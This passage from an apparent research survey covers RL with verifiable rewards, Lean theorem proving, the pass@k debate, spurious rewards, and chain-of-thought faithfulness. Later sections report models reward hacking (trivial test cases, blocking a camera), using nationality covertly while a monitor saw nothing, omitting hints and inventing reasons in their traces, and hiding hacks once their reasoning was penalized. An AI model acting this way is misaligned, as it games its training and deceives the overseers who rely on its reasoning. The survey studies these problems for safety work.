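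The grader judges the process, so a proof can lose its score because of one bad step even if the conclusion is true. It would penalize the face-mask trace, which an answer checker accepts. Training therefore discourages errors in the trace, but it doesn't solve the credit assignment problem, because the prover receives a single reward for the whole proof.

The closest earlier example is the reward model that Lightman and colleagues trained on a process reward model's judgments of whole solutions. It did worse than one trained on step labels. DeepSeekMath-V2's grader also locates the faults in a proof, and the prover uses that information when it rewrites the proof, but the reward formula uses only the scores.

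### Formal proofs

A proof assistant removes the need for a learned judge. In Lean, the proof assistant most widely used in this research, the user writes both the theorem and its proof in a formal language. *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (2026) gives a short example. The theorem assumes that `a = b`, names this fact `h`, and has the goal `b = a`. The proof is the single command `exact h.symm`, which reverses the equality. Such commands are called tactics, and each one changes the list of goals still to prove. Lean translates the finished proof into a more basic form, which a small trusted program called the kernel then checks.

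Lean accepts a proof only if every step follows, so checking the outcome also checks the process. An accepted proof may contain useless steps, but it can't contain trace errors (faulty steps that lead to a correct answer), which are the main weakness of answer checking.

The simplest way to train a prover on this signal is RLVR with Lean as the answer checker. *Leanabell-Prover* (2025) does this with GRPO and rewards only complete proofs. Earlier provers used expert iteration and searched for a proof one tactic at a time, as *Automating Formal Verification with Agent-Guided Tree Search* (2026) describes. Google DeepMind's AlphaProof also continues reinforcement learning on the particular problem it is trying to solve. It reached silver-medal level at the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, and ByteDance's Seed-Prover solved five of the six problems at the 2025 Olympiad.

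Lean also reports which tactics failed, so it can supply step rewards without a PRM. Kim and Yun (2026), in *Process-Verified Reinforcement Learning for Theorem Proving via Lean*, give each tactic the advantage

$$A_{\text{tactic}} = \varphi - \bar g$$

where $\bar g$ is the share of proofs in the group that Lean accepts. The score $\varphi$ is 1 for every tactic in an accepted proof. In a rejected proof, it has one fixed value for tactics before the first error and another from that error onward. The first token of each tactic gets this amount on top of GRPO's usual advantage, so the policy can learn from the tactics even when every proof in a group fails.

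The gains were modest. With 64 attempts per problem, one 7-billion-parameter prover improved from 56.7% to 59.2% on MiniF2F, a set of formalized competition problems, but stayed at about 19% on ProofNet, a set of undergraduate theorems. These figures compare the prover before and after training, so they include the effect of ordinary outcome rewards. Kim and Yun report that adding tactic rewards beat outcome rewards alone in most settings.

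### What the formal statement leaves open

Lean checks that a proof establishes the formal theorem, but not that the theorem matches what its author meant. *The Faithfulness Gap* (2026) gives the example "Every continuous function on a compact set attains its maximum." A faithful translation into Lean has to add that the set is not empty, which mathematicians take for granted. Without that condition the theorem is false, because a function has no maximum on an empty set, so a prover could never earn the reward. Other translation mistakes make the theorem trivial, and the prover still earns the reward for proving it. In a pilot study of graduate-level analysis, a leading system changed the meaning in 19% of its translations.

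Zhang, Gallardo Candela and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Compilation*, tested translations of 227 university-level statements into Lean. A translation passed if it compiled, meaning that it was well formed, and two language models each rated its faithfulness at least 9 out of 10. An agent built on GPT-5.2, which could revise its work using Lean's error messages, produced translations that compiled for 87.2% of the statements, but only 57.7% passed the whole test. Human reviewers confirmed that most of the difference came from real translation errors. Lean's feedback accounted for most of the agent's improvement in compiling, but nearly half of the additional translations that compiled failed the faithfulness test. Rewarding a translator only for code that compiles would therefore encourage reward hacking.

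Newer models make far fewer such mistakes. GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 each had 83% of their translations accepted, without tools, compared with 21% for GPT-5.2. A review of their 54 rejected translations that compiled found only four real errors and attributed most of the other rejections to the judge. Claude Opus 5.5 was one of the two models that did the review, so it was partly checking its own work. On an earlier sample of 59 translations by another system, the automatic test matched the majority verdict of three human reviewers 54 times.

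## Does reinforcement learning add ability or bring out what is there?

Training with GRPO raised R1-Zero's accuracy on AIME 2024 from 15.6% to 77.9%. Because GRPO can reinforce a correct solution only after the model has produced one, researchers disagree about whether the model learned to solve new problems or became reliable on problems it could already solve sometimes. Most of the dispute is about pass@k, the chance that at least one of $k$ responses is correct.

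Suppose a base model solves every problem in a test 10% of the time. After training, it solves half of the problems 90% of the time and the other half never:

| Responses per problem | Base model | Trained model |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 10% | 45% |
| 7 | 52% | 50% |
| 64 | 99.9% | 50% |

The trained model does better when each question is asked once, but the base model takes the lead at seven responses, a point called the crossover. Someone with an answer checker and time for 64 attempts would therefore do better with the base model. Researchers who think training only sharpens existing abilities regard a crossover as their main evidence.

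Pass@k can't measure an absolute limit on a model's ability, because a language model gives every possible text some probability and would write a correct solution to any problem given enough samples. The comparison is informative only for realistic numbers of samples.

### Evidence that training sharpens

The DeepSeekMath team found in 2024 that reinforcement learning raised its 7-billion-parameter model's majority-vote accuracy on GSM8K and MATH but not its pass@k. Majority voting selects the model's most common answer, so accuracy can rise when training moves the right answer from second most common to most common, even if the model could already produce it. The team concluded that training had probably not improved the model's fundamental abilities. It suspected that this was partly because it had trained only on questions from the earlier fine-tuning stage.

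Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, tested this much more widely. They compared Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5 models with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters to versions trained by GRPO. On six sets of math problems, the trained models scored higher at $k = 1$, but the base models caught up after tens or hundreds of samples. On Minerva, which includes many physics problems, the 32-billion-parameter base model led by about 9 points at $k = 128$. The trend was the same in programming and visual reasoning.

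The trained models also solved few problems that their base models did not. The base Qwen2.5-7B model solved 23 of the 30 AIME 2024 problems at least once, and the trained model solved 19 of those 23 and no others. In one group of programming problems, the base model solved 19 of the 20 that the trained model solved.

In a separate run, Yue and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B with GRPO on 2,000 competition problems and tested it on 821 others:

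| Training steps | Pass@1 (%) | Pass@256 (%) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 10.2 | 69.1 |
| 150 | 25.1 | 68.3 |
| 300 | 27.1 | 66.6 |
| 450 | 28.3 | 63.9 |

The first 150 steps raised pass@1 by 15 points and lowered pass@256 by less than one point. The next 300 steps raised pass@1 by only 3 points and lowered pass@256 by more than 4. When the team compared six algorithms on these problems, three had a pass@256 equal to or slightly above the base model's, so some loss of coverage is common but not inevitable.

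One suspected cause is that a trained model's responses become more alike. Yue and colleagues raised the sampling temperature of a trained model until its output was as random as the base model's. Its pass@k improved slightly but stayed below the base model's, so lower randomness explains only part of the loss. They also found that a model fine-tuned on DeepSeek-R1's traces beat its base model at every $k$, presumably because the traces contained methods the base model lacked.

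### Counting only valid reasoning

A model has more chances to guess the right answer when $k$ is large, so the base model's lead at large $k$ could come partly from bad reasoning that happens to end in the right number. Yue and colleagues checked this by reading solutions to problems that the models rarely got right. On GSM8K, the base model had at least one sound solution to 24 of 25 such problems, and the trained model to 23 of 25. On AIME 2024, after they removed problems that were easy to guess, the counts were 5 of 6 and 4 of 6. The base model could therefore reach the answer to most of these problems through sound reasoning, although the AIME sample is tiny.

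*Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (Wen, Liu and colleagues, 2025) introduces CoT-Pass@K, the chance that at least one of $K$ responses has both the right answer and a correct, complete chain of thought. If a model reaches the right answer in four of 1,000 responses, but always through faulty steps, the problem counts toward pass@1000 but not CoT-Pass@1000.

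The study compared Qwen2.5-32B with a version trained using DAPO, and had an 8-billion-parameter reasoning model judge each chain of thought several times. The base model caught up on ordinary pass@K. On CoT-Pass@K, the trained model stayed ahead on AIME 2024 and AIME 2025 for every $K$ up to 1,024. The gap was clearest on AIME 2025, whose problems appeared after the base model's training data ended. The two models differed little on MATH-500 and AMC23, and the trained model showed no improvement on Minerva.

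Wen and colleagues also show why a reward for answers alone should favor sound reasoning. Let $p$ be the share of chains that are correct. A correct chain reaches the right answer with probability $\alpha$, and a faulty one with a lower probability $\beta$. In a large group, the average GRPO advantages are

$$\hat A_{\text{correct}} = \frac{(1-p)(\alpha-\beta)}{\sigma}, \qquad \hat A_{\text{faulty}} = -\frac{p(\alpha-\beta)}{\sigma}$$

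where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the rewards. With $p = 0.2$, $\alpha = 0.9$ and $\beta = 0.1$, these are +1.46 and −0.36. The argument needs $p$ to be above zero, so it describes a model that already reasons correctly now and then and learns to do so more often. That is a valuable kind of sharpening, and it leaves open whether training can produce reasoning that the base model never would.

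Lucky answers also can't explain the crossovers in programming, because guessing code that passes every unit test is nearly impossible. The judge in this study was a small model that sometimes gave contradictory verdicts, although the team checked some of the hardest ones by hand.

### Gains from random rewards

If training mostly brings out existing habits, a reward might work even if it carries no information. Shao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Spurious Rewards*, trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with GRPO on several useless or misleading rewards. The model's accuracy on MATH-500 started at 49.4% and rose by these amounts:

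| Responses that earned a reward | Gain (points) |
| --- | --- |
| Those with the correct answer | 29.1 |
| Those matching the original model's majority vote | 27.1 |
| Those matching a particular wrong answer | 24.1 |
| A random half | 21.4 |
| Any with an answer in the required box | 13.8 |

The random and wrong-answer rewards nearly always failed on Llama and OLMo models. Qwen2.5-Math's unusual habit of reasoning in Python code that it could not run may explain part of the difference. Before training, 65% of its answers used such code, and 60.9% of those were right, compared with 28.0% of the others. Training on any of the false rewards raised the share of answers with code to about 90% or more. But if the two accuracies stayed fixed, even writing code every time would raise the model's overall accuracy only to 60.9%, an increase about half as large as the one from random rewards.

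In a 2026 revision, Shao and colleagues attribute the effect to GRPO's clipping. Clipping lets likely tokens gain more probability in one round than rare ones, so it can amplify behavior that is already common.

The starting score may also have been underestimated. Graphcore's *Spurious Rewards*, a summary of the paper, notes that other measurements put the untrained model at 64.3%. From that baseline, the correct reward would have added about 14 points and the random one about 6. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu, who criticized the baselines in several such papers, argue that reinforcement learning should at least outperform putting a few worked examples in the prompt, which requires no training.

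A third problem is contamination. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning or Memorization?*, gave models only the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem. Qwen2.5-Math-7B completed 54.6% of the problems word for word and answered 53.6% correctly. The figures for Llama-3.1-8B were 3.8% and 2.4%. On a test released after the Qwen model, Qwen's figures fell to 0% and 2%.

Wu and colleagues then generated new arithmetic problems that no model could have seen. Correct rewards improved the Qwen model steadily, random rewards made training unstable, and rewarding wrong answers quickly harmed it. This is good evidence that false rewards teach no arithmetic. It is weaker evidence that memorization caused the gains on MATH-500, because a model's other habits may also help less with long calculations. *Spurious Rewards* reports a similar result on real contest problems. Random rewards added 10.2 points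 on AIME 2024, but none of the substitute rewards added more than 4.5 on AIME 2025.

Researchers still disagree about the cause. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) proposes that false rewards switch the model from reasoning to retrieving stored answers. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) doubts that contamination is responsible, arguing that the training problems were new to Qwen. However, Wu and colleagues' evidence concerns the test problems. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review, considers the question open because the studies used different prompts, clipping and models.

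The effect also appears in models other than Qwen. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) trained an OLMo-2 model with coin-toss rewards on prompts made of random tokens. The outcome differed sharply depending on whether the prompts also included instructions to solve a math problem, and Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B showed the same pattern. The paper therefore suggests using random rewards to measure what a model can already do. A training method that has been tested only on Qwen2.5 and older benchmarks needs to be compared with random rewards before anyone can credit its reward with the improvement.

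### Longer training and stricter tests

ProRL (prolonged reinforcement learning), a 2025 project, challenged the sharpening view. Its developers suspected that earlier runs had been too short, and too limited to one subject, for models to discover anything. According to Wen and colleagues, ProRL's developers found new reasoning patterns after longer training but also acknowledged a loss in pass@k. AceReason-Nemotron's developers reported gains in pass@k for up to 1,024 samples.

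Yang (2026), in *When Pass@k Crossovers Are Real—and Why*, tested both models. Pass@k curves are easy to misread, because the values at neighboring $k$ come from the same responses and rise or fall together. Yang counted a crossover as established only if the trained model was clearly ahead at some $k$ and clearly behind at a larger one, allowing for chance across the whole curve. The main test had 1,060 competition problems, with 128 responses to each. All four trained models had started from models distilled from DeepSeek-R1, and the table gives their lead over those starting models in percentage points:

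| Trained model | Parameters | Lead at $k=1$ | Lead at $k=128$ |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ProRL | 1.5 billion | +11.4 | −2.1 |
| DeepScaleR | 1.5 billion | +7.6 | −2.0 |
| AceReason-Nemotron | 7 billion | +5.3 | +0.8 |
| Skywork-OR1 | 7 billion | +3.7 | −0.1 |

Both crossovers in the smaller models, including ProRL's, are statistically reliable. Neither larger model showed a reliable loss. Size may not explain the difference, since the models also differed in their training.

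Yang also retested the four main math models from Yue and colleagues' study. The curves crossed for all four, after 25 to 74 samples, but only the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model met the criterion, and it no longer did after a correction for testing many models. The other three crossovers may still be real, because a test with 1,000 problems often misses a loss of one or two points.

The limit on response length can hide a crossover or create one. With a limit of 8,000 tokens, 30.6% of responses from DeepScaleR's starting model hit the limit, compared with 12.2% of DeepScaleR's, and DeepScaleR stayed ahead at every $k$ tested. With a limit of 32,000 tokens, few responses were cut short and the crossover was clear.

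### Some problems gained, others lost

Two AIME problems in Yang's data closely resemble the invented example at the start. ProRL's starting model solved each problem in 14 of 128 attempts. After training, the model solved one of them 105 times and never solved the other.

ProRL failed every attempt at 33 problems that its starting model had solved at least once, and it solved 11 that the starting model had not. Without those 33 problems, about 3% of the test, the crossover disappears. On problems like these, the trained model nearly always finished its response normally but kept giving the same wrong answer. In half the cases, that answer had already been the starting model's most common mistake. Yang gave ProRL the first 4,096 tokens of a correct solution to each of nine such problems from an earlier test, and it reached the right answer only 17% of the time.

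Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, explain why ordinary training does so little for pass@k. If a policy solves a problem once in eight attempts, its success rate is probably around 1/8, and its pass@256 is then

$$1 - (7/8)^{256} \approx 1$$

Further training on that problem can't raise pass@256, but it can make the policy's responses more alike. When the team trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on MATH, extending the run from 5 to 20 passes through the data raised pass@1 on two harder tests from 37.3% to 37.7%, while pass@256 fell from 75.2% to 70.6%.

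During this training, some problems that the base model had failed in all 256 attempts became solvable, but a larger number became unsolvable. Yuan and colleagues then updated the model only on problems it had just failed in all eight attempts, and its pass@256 rose above the base model's on difficult tests. Those attempts included no successes to reinforce, so the benefit presumably came from making failed approaches less likely.

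One risk of training on very hard problems is that the rare rewarded response may be a fluke. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) describes a model that earned the reward on a geometry problem by writing the answer, 40, with no reasoning. In the paper's experiments with GRPO, medium-difficulty problems raised accuracy most, and leaving out the hardest problems gave better results than using the full dataset.

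Theory also allows for both outcomes. *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) argues that RLVR without outside exploration mostly reweights what the base model already contains. *There Is No Free Lunch in RLVR* (2026) proves that a crossover occurs if and only if the losses from training extend through a finely graded range of very hard problems. On this account, Yue and colleagues and the ProRL team observed two cases of the same rule.

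The claim that RLVR never adds an ability is nearly impossible to test, because a model that solves a problem once in 1,000 attempts has a 77% chance of failing 256 times in a row. A success that looks new after training may therefore have been possible before. On mathematics, in several models with 1.5 to 7 billion parameters, RLVR greatly raises accuracy on a single try, but the trained model often solves a few percent fewer problems than its starting model when both get a hundred or more tries. The evidence for this pattern is weaker in models of 14 and 32 billion parameters. It is mixed for programming, where Yue and colleagues found that the starting model overtook the trained one given enough tries, and Yang, testing other models, found no reliable crossover. The largest model in these comparisons has 32 billion parameters, and Yue and colleagues' run lasted 450 steps. R1-Zero has 671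 billion parameters and was trained for 10,400 steps, so these comparisons can't show whether large-scale training has the same limits.

### Does fine-tuning only memorize?

A related claim is that reinforcement learning generalizes while supervised fine-tuning memorizes. In earlier comparisons, models trained by reinforcement learning on mathematics also improved in other subjects, while models trained by supervised fine-tuning improved mainly on problems like the ones in their training data.

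Hou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking "RL Generalizes, SFT Memorizes"*, trace the difference to the fine-tuning data. They trained Qwen2.5-7B on math problems and tested it on mathematics and 12 other reasoning tasks. GRPO raised its average score from 42.7 to 50.9 in mathematics and from 33.8 to 43.8 on the other tasks. Fine-tuning on one correct solution per problem worked about as well in mathematics but worse on the other tasks, whether the solutions came from a stronger model, Qwen3-14B, or from the GRPO-trained model. Solutions from the GRPO-trained model gave better results than those from Qwen3-14B.

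But GRPO had trained on eight responses per problem, not one. When Hou and colleagues fine-tuned on as many correct solutions as GRPO had produced, about 39,000, most of the gap closed. Adding about 98,000 incorrect solutions, to match the total number of responses, closed the rest, perhaps because wrong solutions contain many good steps. Fine-tuning generalized better than GRPO when 90% of the data came from the GRPO-trained model and 10% from Qwen3-14B.

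The larger datasets contained more of the rarely used solution methods, and the fine-tuned models used these methods to solve more questions in other subjects. This fits a controlled experiment by Yang, in which fine-tuning preserved more variety than GRPO. Starting from Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, GRPO cut the average number of different answers per problem from 18.2 to about 4, while fine-tuning on reference solutions cut it to 8.6. On 3,000 new problems, one GRPO version gained 23 points with one sample per problem ($k = 1$), and fine-tuning gained 12. With 4,096 samples per problem, the four GRPO versions solved 10 to 17 fewer problems than the base model, and the fine-tuned model solved 24 more. The reference solutions provided information that was not available to GRPO.

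Answer format may also explain part of the original gap. On MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice exam with up to ten options, Hou and colleagues' base model scored 9.2%, the GRPO model 45.7% and the model fine-tuned on Qwen3-14B's solutions 1.1%. Because 1.1% is far below random guessing, the grading program probably often found no usable answer. This exam accounts for about 3 of the 10 points GRPO gained outside mathematics.

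These results contradict the simple view that fine-tuning memorizes while reinforcement learning generalizes, at least for Qwen models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. However, fine-tuning does not replace reinforcement learning, because the best fine-tuning data came mostly from a model already trained with GRPO.

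## What training does to the honesty and readability of reasoning

A reward for right answers doesn't depend on whether anyone can read or trust the reasoning behind them. Some safety researchers therefore want training to reward good reasoning steps, so that models reason in ways people understand and approve of. Others warn that rewarding written steps can teach a model to write whatever scores well, whether or not it reflects how the model reached its answer.

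### The safety case for judging steps

Andreas Stuhlmüller and Jungwon Byun argued for process supervision in *The spectrum* (2022), from Ought, a research organization working on tools for reviewing scientific literature. They gave the example of the James Webb Space Telescope, which engineers expected to work because they understood its plan and its parts, not because they had seen similar telescopes succeed. They wanted people to be able to trust AI systems for the same reason. Developers would split a long task into short ones that make sense on their own, and train the system on human demonstrations or feedback for each.

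Process supervision would help with tasks whose outcomes are hard to collect, such as forecasts that take decades to check. It would also avoid relying on a measure of success that a capable system could raise by corrupting a sensor or an institution instead of doing the job. But Stuhlmüller and Byun conceded that training a whole system on one metric will almost always improve that metric more than process supervision will. In vision and language, systems trained this way had already replaced more structured ones. DeepSeek-R1 continued the pattern, as its reasoning training rewarded mainly final answers.

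Uesato and colleagues make the point about corrupted measures more precise with the example of an assistant that talks to the same users repeatedly. It could please them by steering them toward preferences that are easier to satisfy. Suppose an honest action earns a rating of 0.8 and changes nothing, while a manipulative one earns 0.5 but raises each of the next ten ratings by 0.1. If the developer rewards total satisfaction, the manipulative action is worth 1.5, so training favors it. If each rating rewards only the action it describes, training favors the honest action, 0.8 to 0.5. The assistant might still manipulate users by accident, but training would no longer favor an action because it improves later ratings.

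Developers could instead penalize manipulation whenever they notice it. This would not address the cases they miss, and a gradual change in what users want is hard to notice. Uesato and colleagues could not test the argument on GSM8K because school math problems contain nothing for a model to tamper with.

### MONA: rewarding each action on its own

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, built such tests at Google DeepMind. The name stands for Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval. When ordinary reinforcement learning chooses the action at step $t$, it counts the rewards of all later steps. MONA replaces those with an overseer's forecast:

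$$\text{ordinary: } \; r_t + \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{j>t} r_j\Big] \qquad\qquad \text{MONA: } \; r_t + A_t$$

Here $A_t$ is the overseer's judgment of how useful the action will be later, made without seeing its consequences. Because the overseer does the planning ahead, the model learns a long-term plan only if the overseer can see why each step is useful. Farquhar and colleagues prove that, under MONA, the model has no incentive to use an action to influence any later state or reward. It still has an incentive to choose actions that look good to the overseer now.

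In their programming test, a Gemini 1.5 Flash model wrote ten test cases for a problem and then a program. A second model scored the test cases for validity and correctness, but not for covering the whole problem. The first model then earned a reward when its program passed them. With ordinary reinforcement learning, this reward also reinforced the test cases that had made it easy to earn, so the model learned to write correct but trivial ones. Its measured reward rose, but its programs did badly on a separate set of thorough tests. Training with MONA produced better programs, although the measured reward was lower.

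Both methods used the same rewards, including the score for the test cases, so adding a reward for each step was not enough to prevent the hack. The hack depended on whether the second reward also counted towards the first step. The set-up was artificial, because the team told the model to program badly at the start. Otherwise, the model would have been too good at these problems to leave much room for training.

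Another test used simulated loan applications. Using the applicant's nationality would have raised the reward, but a monitor penalized any mention of it. After ordinary reinforcement learning, the model's text did not mention nationality, yet changing only the applicant's nationality changed many decisions. After training with MONA, changing the nationality made almost no difference.

The longest task was a small grid on which an agent pushes a box into a hole for a reward of 1. A camera ends the episode when it sees a box go in, so an agent that blocks the camera can push in a second box and earn the reward twice. Heath (2026), in *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, reports rates from the team's released data. Ordinary reinforcement learning led to this hack 91.5% of the time. With MONA and a perfect overseer, the rate was 0.0%, and the agent did the task as intended 99.9% of the time.

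A real overseer will not be perfect. Heath replaced the perfect overseer with a trained classifier, and in the best run the agent never hacked the reward but did the task as intended only 11.9% of the time. That run lasted 1,536 training steps, compared with about a million in the original experiment, so the agent may have had too little training.

MONA also limits what a model can learn. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of AlphaGo's "Move 37", a brilliant move in a 2016 match that expert Go players first took for a mistake. An overseer who saw no point in the move would not have approved it. Farquhar and colleagues did not recommend MONA for the systems of 2025, in which developers could still detect and correct reward hacking.

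### Which step rewards remove the incentive

The overseer's forecast must not depend on results. Farquhar and colleagues computed approval by having a frozen model finish the loan task and then checking the frozen model's decision. The hack came back because the trained model learned to influence the frozen one.

This condition excludes much of what researchers call process supervision. Farquhar and colleagues explicitly rule out step labels made from rollouts, such as Math-Shepherd's. Progress rewards and PRIME's token scores are also derived from outcomes. Human labels such as PRM800K's are better suited because the labeler judges the step itself.

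Even with human labels, the training algorithm can restore the incentive. DeepSeekMath's step-reward version of GRPO credits each step with the scores of all later steps, so an early step would earn more credit if it made later ones easier to score well. DeepMind's 2022 experiment came closer to MONA because it selected each step by that step's own PRM score, although the PRM had started as a copy of an outcome reward model.

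MONA does not protect against a misleading chain of thought. In MONA, a step ends when the model receives a reward or a response from its environment. If a developer gives one reward to a trace and its answer together, they form a single step, however many lines the trace has. Short-sighted training then still leaves the model an incentive to write lines that look good, because they can raise the reward for that step.

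### Planting hints and editing traces

Uesato and colleagues cautioned that a written trace need not represent a model's internal reasoning, most of which happens in the network's activations. Because researchers can't read reasons directly from those activations, they test a trace's faithfulness by changing something that should matter and checking how the answer and the trace change.

In *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Turpin, Michael and colleagues (2023) planted cues in multiple-choice questions, such as a user's suggested answer or a set of worked examples in which the correct option was always (A). The cues lowered the accuracy of GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 by as much as 36 points. Only one of 426 explanations for answers that followed a cue mentioned the cue. The others gave other reasons for the cued answer.

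Those models had no special training in reasoning. Anthropic's *Reasoning models don't always say what they think* (2025) repeated the test on two models that had such training, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1. For example, a model might answer C to a question, then switch to A when the tester adds a line in which a professor recommends A. The hint very probably caused the change, so a faithful trace would mention it. Averaged over several kinds of hint, Claude's traces mentioned the hint 25% of the time and R1's 39%. For a hint that presented the answer as the result of unauthorized access, the rates were 41% and 19%. The traces that left out the hint were longer on average, so lack of space doesn't explain the omissions.

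Anthropic also measured how outcome-based training affects these rates. Reinforcement learning on difficult math and programming tasks at first raised the share of traces that mentioned the hint, by a relative 63% on MMLU and 41% on GPQA, but the share then leveled off at 28% and 20%, respectively. Rewarding right answers therefore made traces somewhat more faithful, perhaps because the model learned to rely more on what it wrote, but most traces still did not mention the hint.

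In a further experiment, training rewarded models for choosing wrong answers that a hint pointed to. The models learned to choose the hinted answer more than 99% of the time, but in most of the settings their traces mentioned the hint less than 2% of the time. They often invented an argument for the wrong answer. The reward depended only on the answer, so the models would not have been penalized for mentioning the hint.

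In one run of the loan experiment, Farquhar and colleagues accidentally reversed the sign of the monitor's score, so that it rewarded mentions of nationality. The model still didn't mention nationality but let it affect decisions. They suspect that the model was already avoiding the subject before training began. When a model's reasoning leaves something out, that is therefore weak evidence that a penalty taught the model to omit it.

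Anthropic acknowledges that hints are a limited test. A model can answer many multiple-choice questions without writing any steps, so its answer may depend little on its trace. Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023) studied this in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* by cutting the trace short or inserting a mistake, then having the model answer from the edited version. If the answer stays the same, the model was probably not relying on the steps.

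Writing a chain of thought changed the answer more than 60% of the time on a set of algebra problems, but less than 10% of the time on three sets of school science questions. Larger models relied less on their traces on most of the tasks, presumably because they could answer more of the questions directly. These results fit the theory that written steps matter most when a problem needs many operations in sequence. But editing a trace only tests whether the model uses it. A model could depend on every written step and still leave out a hint that also influenced its answer.

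### A penalty that reached the written reasoning

In 2026 Google published figures on what happens when training does put pressure on the text. Dragan and Popa (2026), in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, describe a run in which Google accidentally applied a penalty for taking shortcuts to a model's written reasoning. The shortcuts were forms of reward hacking. The details come from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), in a passage that Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes:

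| Measure | Change during training |
| --- | --- |
| Words associated with hacking in the reasoning | Down 61% |
| Features of solutions associated with hacking | Up 26% |
| Share of hacks that the reasoning did not mention | From 11.2% to 36.4% |

Anyone judging the run by its reasoning would have concluded that hacking had fallen by more than half, when it had probably increased. If the 26% rise applies to the hacks themselves, there were 1,260 hacks at the end for every 1,000 at the start. Hacks not mentioned in the reasoning rose from 112 to about 459, while those mentioned fell only from 888 to about 801. In that case, most of the drop in hacking words must have come from traces that discussed a hack more briefly or contained no hack.

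Google also did a comparison run in which the penalty was computed without the reasoning, and the amount of talk about hacking stayed roughly constant. This is better evidence of cause than the loan experiment provides, because removing the pressure removed the effect. But it is only one pair of runs, and the penalized run was small and did not contribute to any production model. Nearly two-thirds of the hacks were also still visible in the reasoning at the end.

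Google's model mentioned almost 89% of its hacks before the penalty took effect, while Anthropic's models mentioned hints less than 2% of the time in most settings. The difference may come from the kind of shortcut. A model may need to work out a shortcut in writing before it can use it, but it can choose a suggested answer without any work.

Dragan and Popa use the case to explain why Google does not penalize what a model writes in its reasoning. Developers can break such a rule without meaning to. According to Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes*, Anthropic accidentally exposed the reasoning of Claude Mythos Preview to its training signal in about 8% of episodes. This was at least the company's second such incident. Redwood Research argues that the error makes the model's reasoning less reliable as evidence of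 whether it intends to misbehave.

### Keeping the reasoning readable

A faithful trace is of little use if nobody can follow it. R1-Zero mixed Chinese with English because its base model had learned from text in several languages and nothing in its reward favored keeping to one. The language reward that DeepSeek added for R1 is a simple share:

$$r_{\text{language}} = \frac{\text{words in the target language}}{\text{all words in the chain of thought}}$$

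A trace of 500 words with 400 in the target language gets a language reward of 0.8, which *DeepSeek-R1* adds directly to the other rewards. A correct answer earns a full point, but even a small difference in the language reward can have a large effect because GRPO compares responses within a group. If four responses are all correct and their language scores are 1, 1, 1 and 0.8, the advantages are +0.58 for each of the first three and −1.73 for the last. These are as large as if the last response had been the only wrong one. On questions that the model always solves, the language reward can therefore determine the whole update.

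DeepSeek tested the language-consistency reward on a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model fine-tuned on the same readable traces as R1. The model kept to one language throughout training with the reward, but mixed languages more and more without it. The reward left accuracy in mathematics about the same and slightly lowered programming scores. DeepSeek kept it despite the lower scores because people prefer reasoning they can read.

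Like Google's penalty, the language reward puts pressure on the written reasoning, but it doesn't depend on which reasons the model gives. A model can mention a shortcut in English as easily as in a mixture of languages. DeepSeek applied R1's helpfulness reward only to the final summary, to interfere less with the reasoning. The safety reward also covered the reasoning and penalized harmful content in it. Like Google's penalty, the safety reward could lead a model to stop writing something down without changing what it does.

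### Correct steps and disclosed reasons

Process supervision is meant to produce correct steps, while faithfulness tests check whether a trace discloses what determined the answer. A trace can have either property without the other, so a low trace error rate is not evidence of faithfulness. In the face-mask trace, the model may have followed its muddled second step exactly as written. A model that copied a hinted answer could write a flawless proof of it afterward, and a PRM would give every step a high score.

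The two aims conflict when a model has a shortcut it doesn't need to write down. A line such as "the professor recommends A, so the answer is A" is a bad argument, and a good PRM should mark it as one. It is also an honest account of the model's answer. Suppose that taking the shortcut raises the outcome reward by $g$, and that the penalty is $c$:

| What the model does | Penalty for writing about the shortcut | Penalty for taking the shortcut |
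| --- | --- | --- |
| Takes it and mentions it | $g - c$ | $g - c$ |
| Takes it without mentioning it | $g$ | $g - c$ |
| Doesn't take it | 0 | 0 |

If the penalty depends on the text, the model always gets the most reward by taking the shortcut without mentioning it. If the penalty depends on the action and $c$ is larger than $g$, the model gets the most reward by not taking the shortcut, and it gains nothing by hiding one. Penalizing the action requires a way to detect the shortcut without reading the reasoning, such as inspecting the finished program. When developers have no such method, the reasoning may be their best evidence, and training on it makes that evidence less reliable.

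The conflict is smaller on problems that a model can't solve without writing out the steps. Omitting or falsifying a necessary step would usually make the answer wrong, so rewarding correct steps and rewarding right answers both favor a trace that the model uses to reach its answer. Competition mathematics, where PRMs have worked best, is probably closer to this case than the multiple-choice questions in the hint experiments. Even there, a policy can learn to write steps that raise its PRM score without helping to solve the problem, as happened with the "Happy Birthday" replies.

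These experiments don't show how much a PRM reward changes disclosure. The tests of PURE and VeriGate measured accuracy and reward hacking, and DeepMind's annotators looked for wrong steps. Anthropic's hint experiments used rewards for answers, and Google's penalty targeted talk of shortcuts, not incorrect steps. A direct test would train the same model with and without a PRM reward, then give both versions questions containing the same hints.
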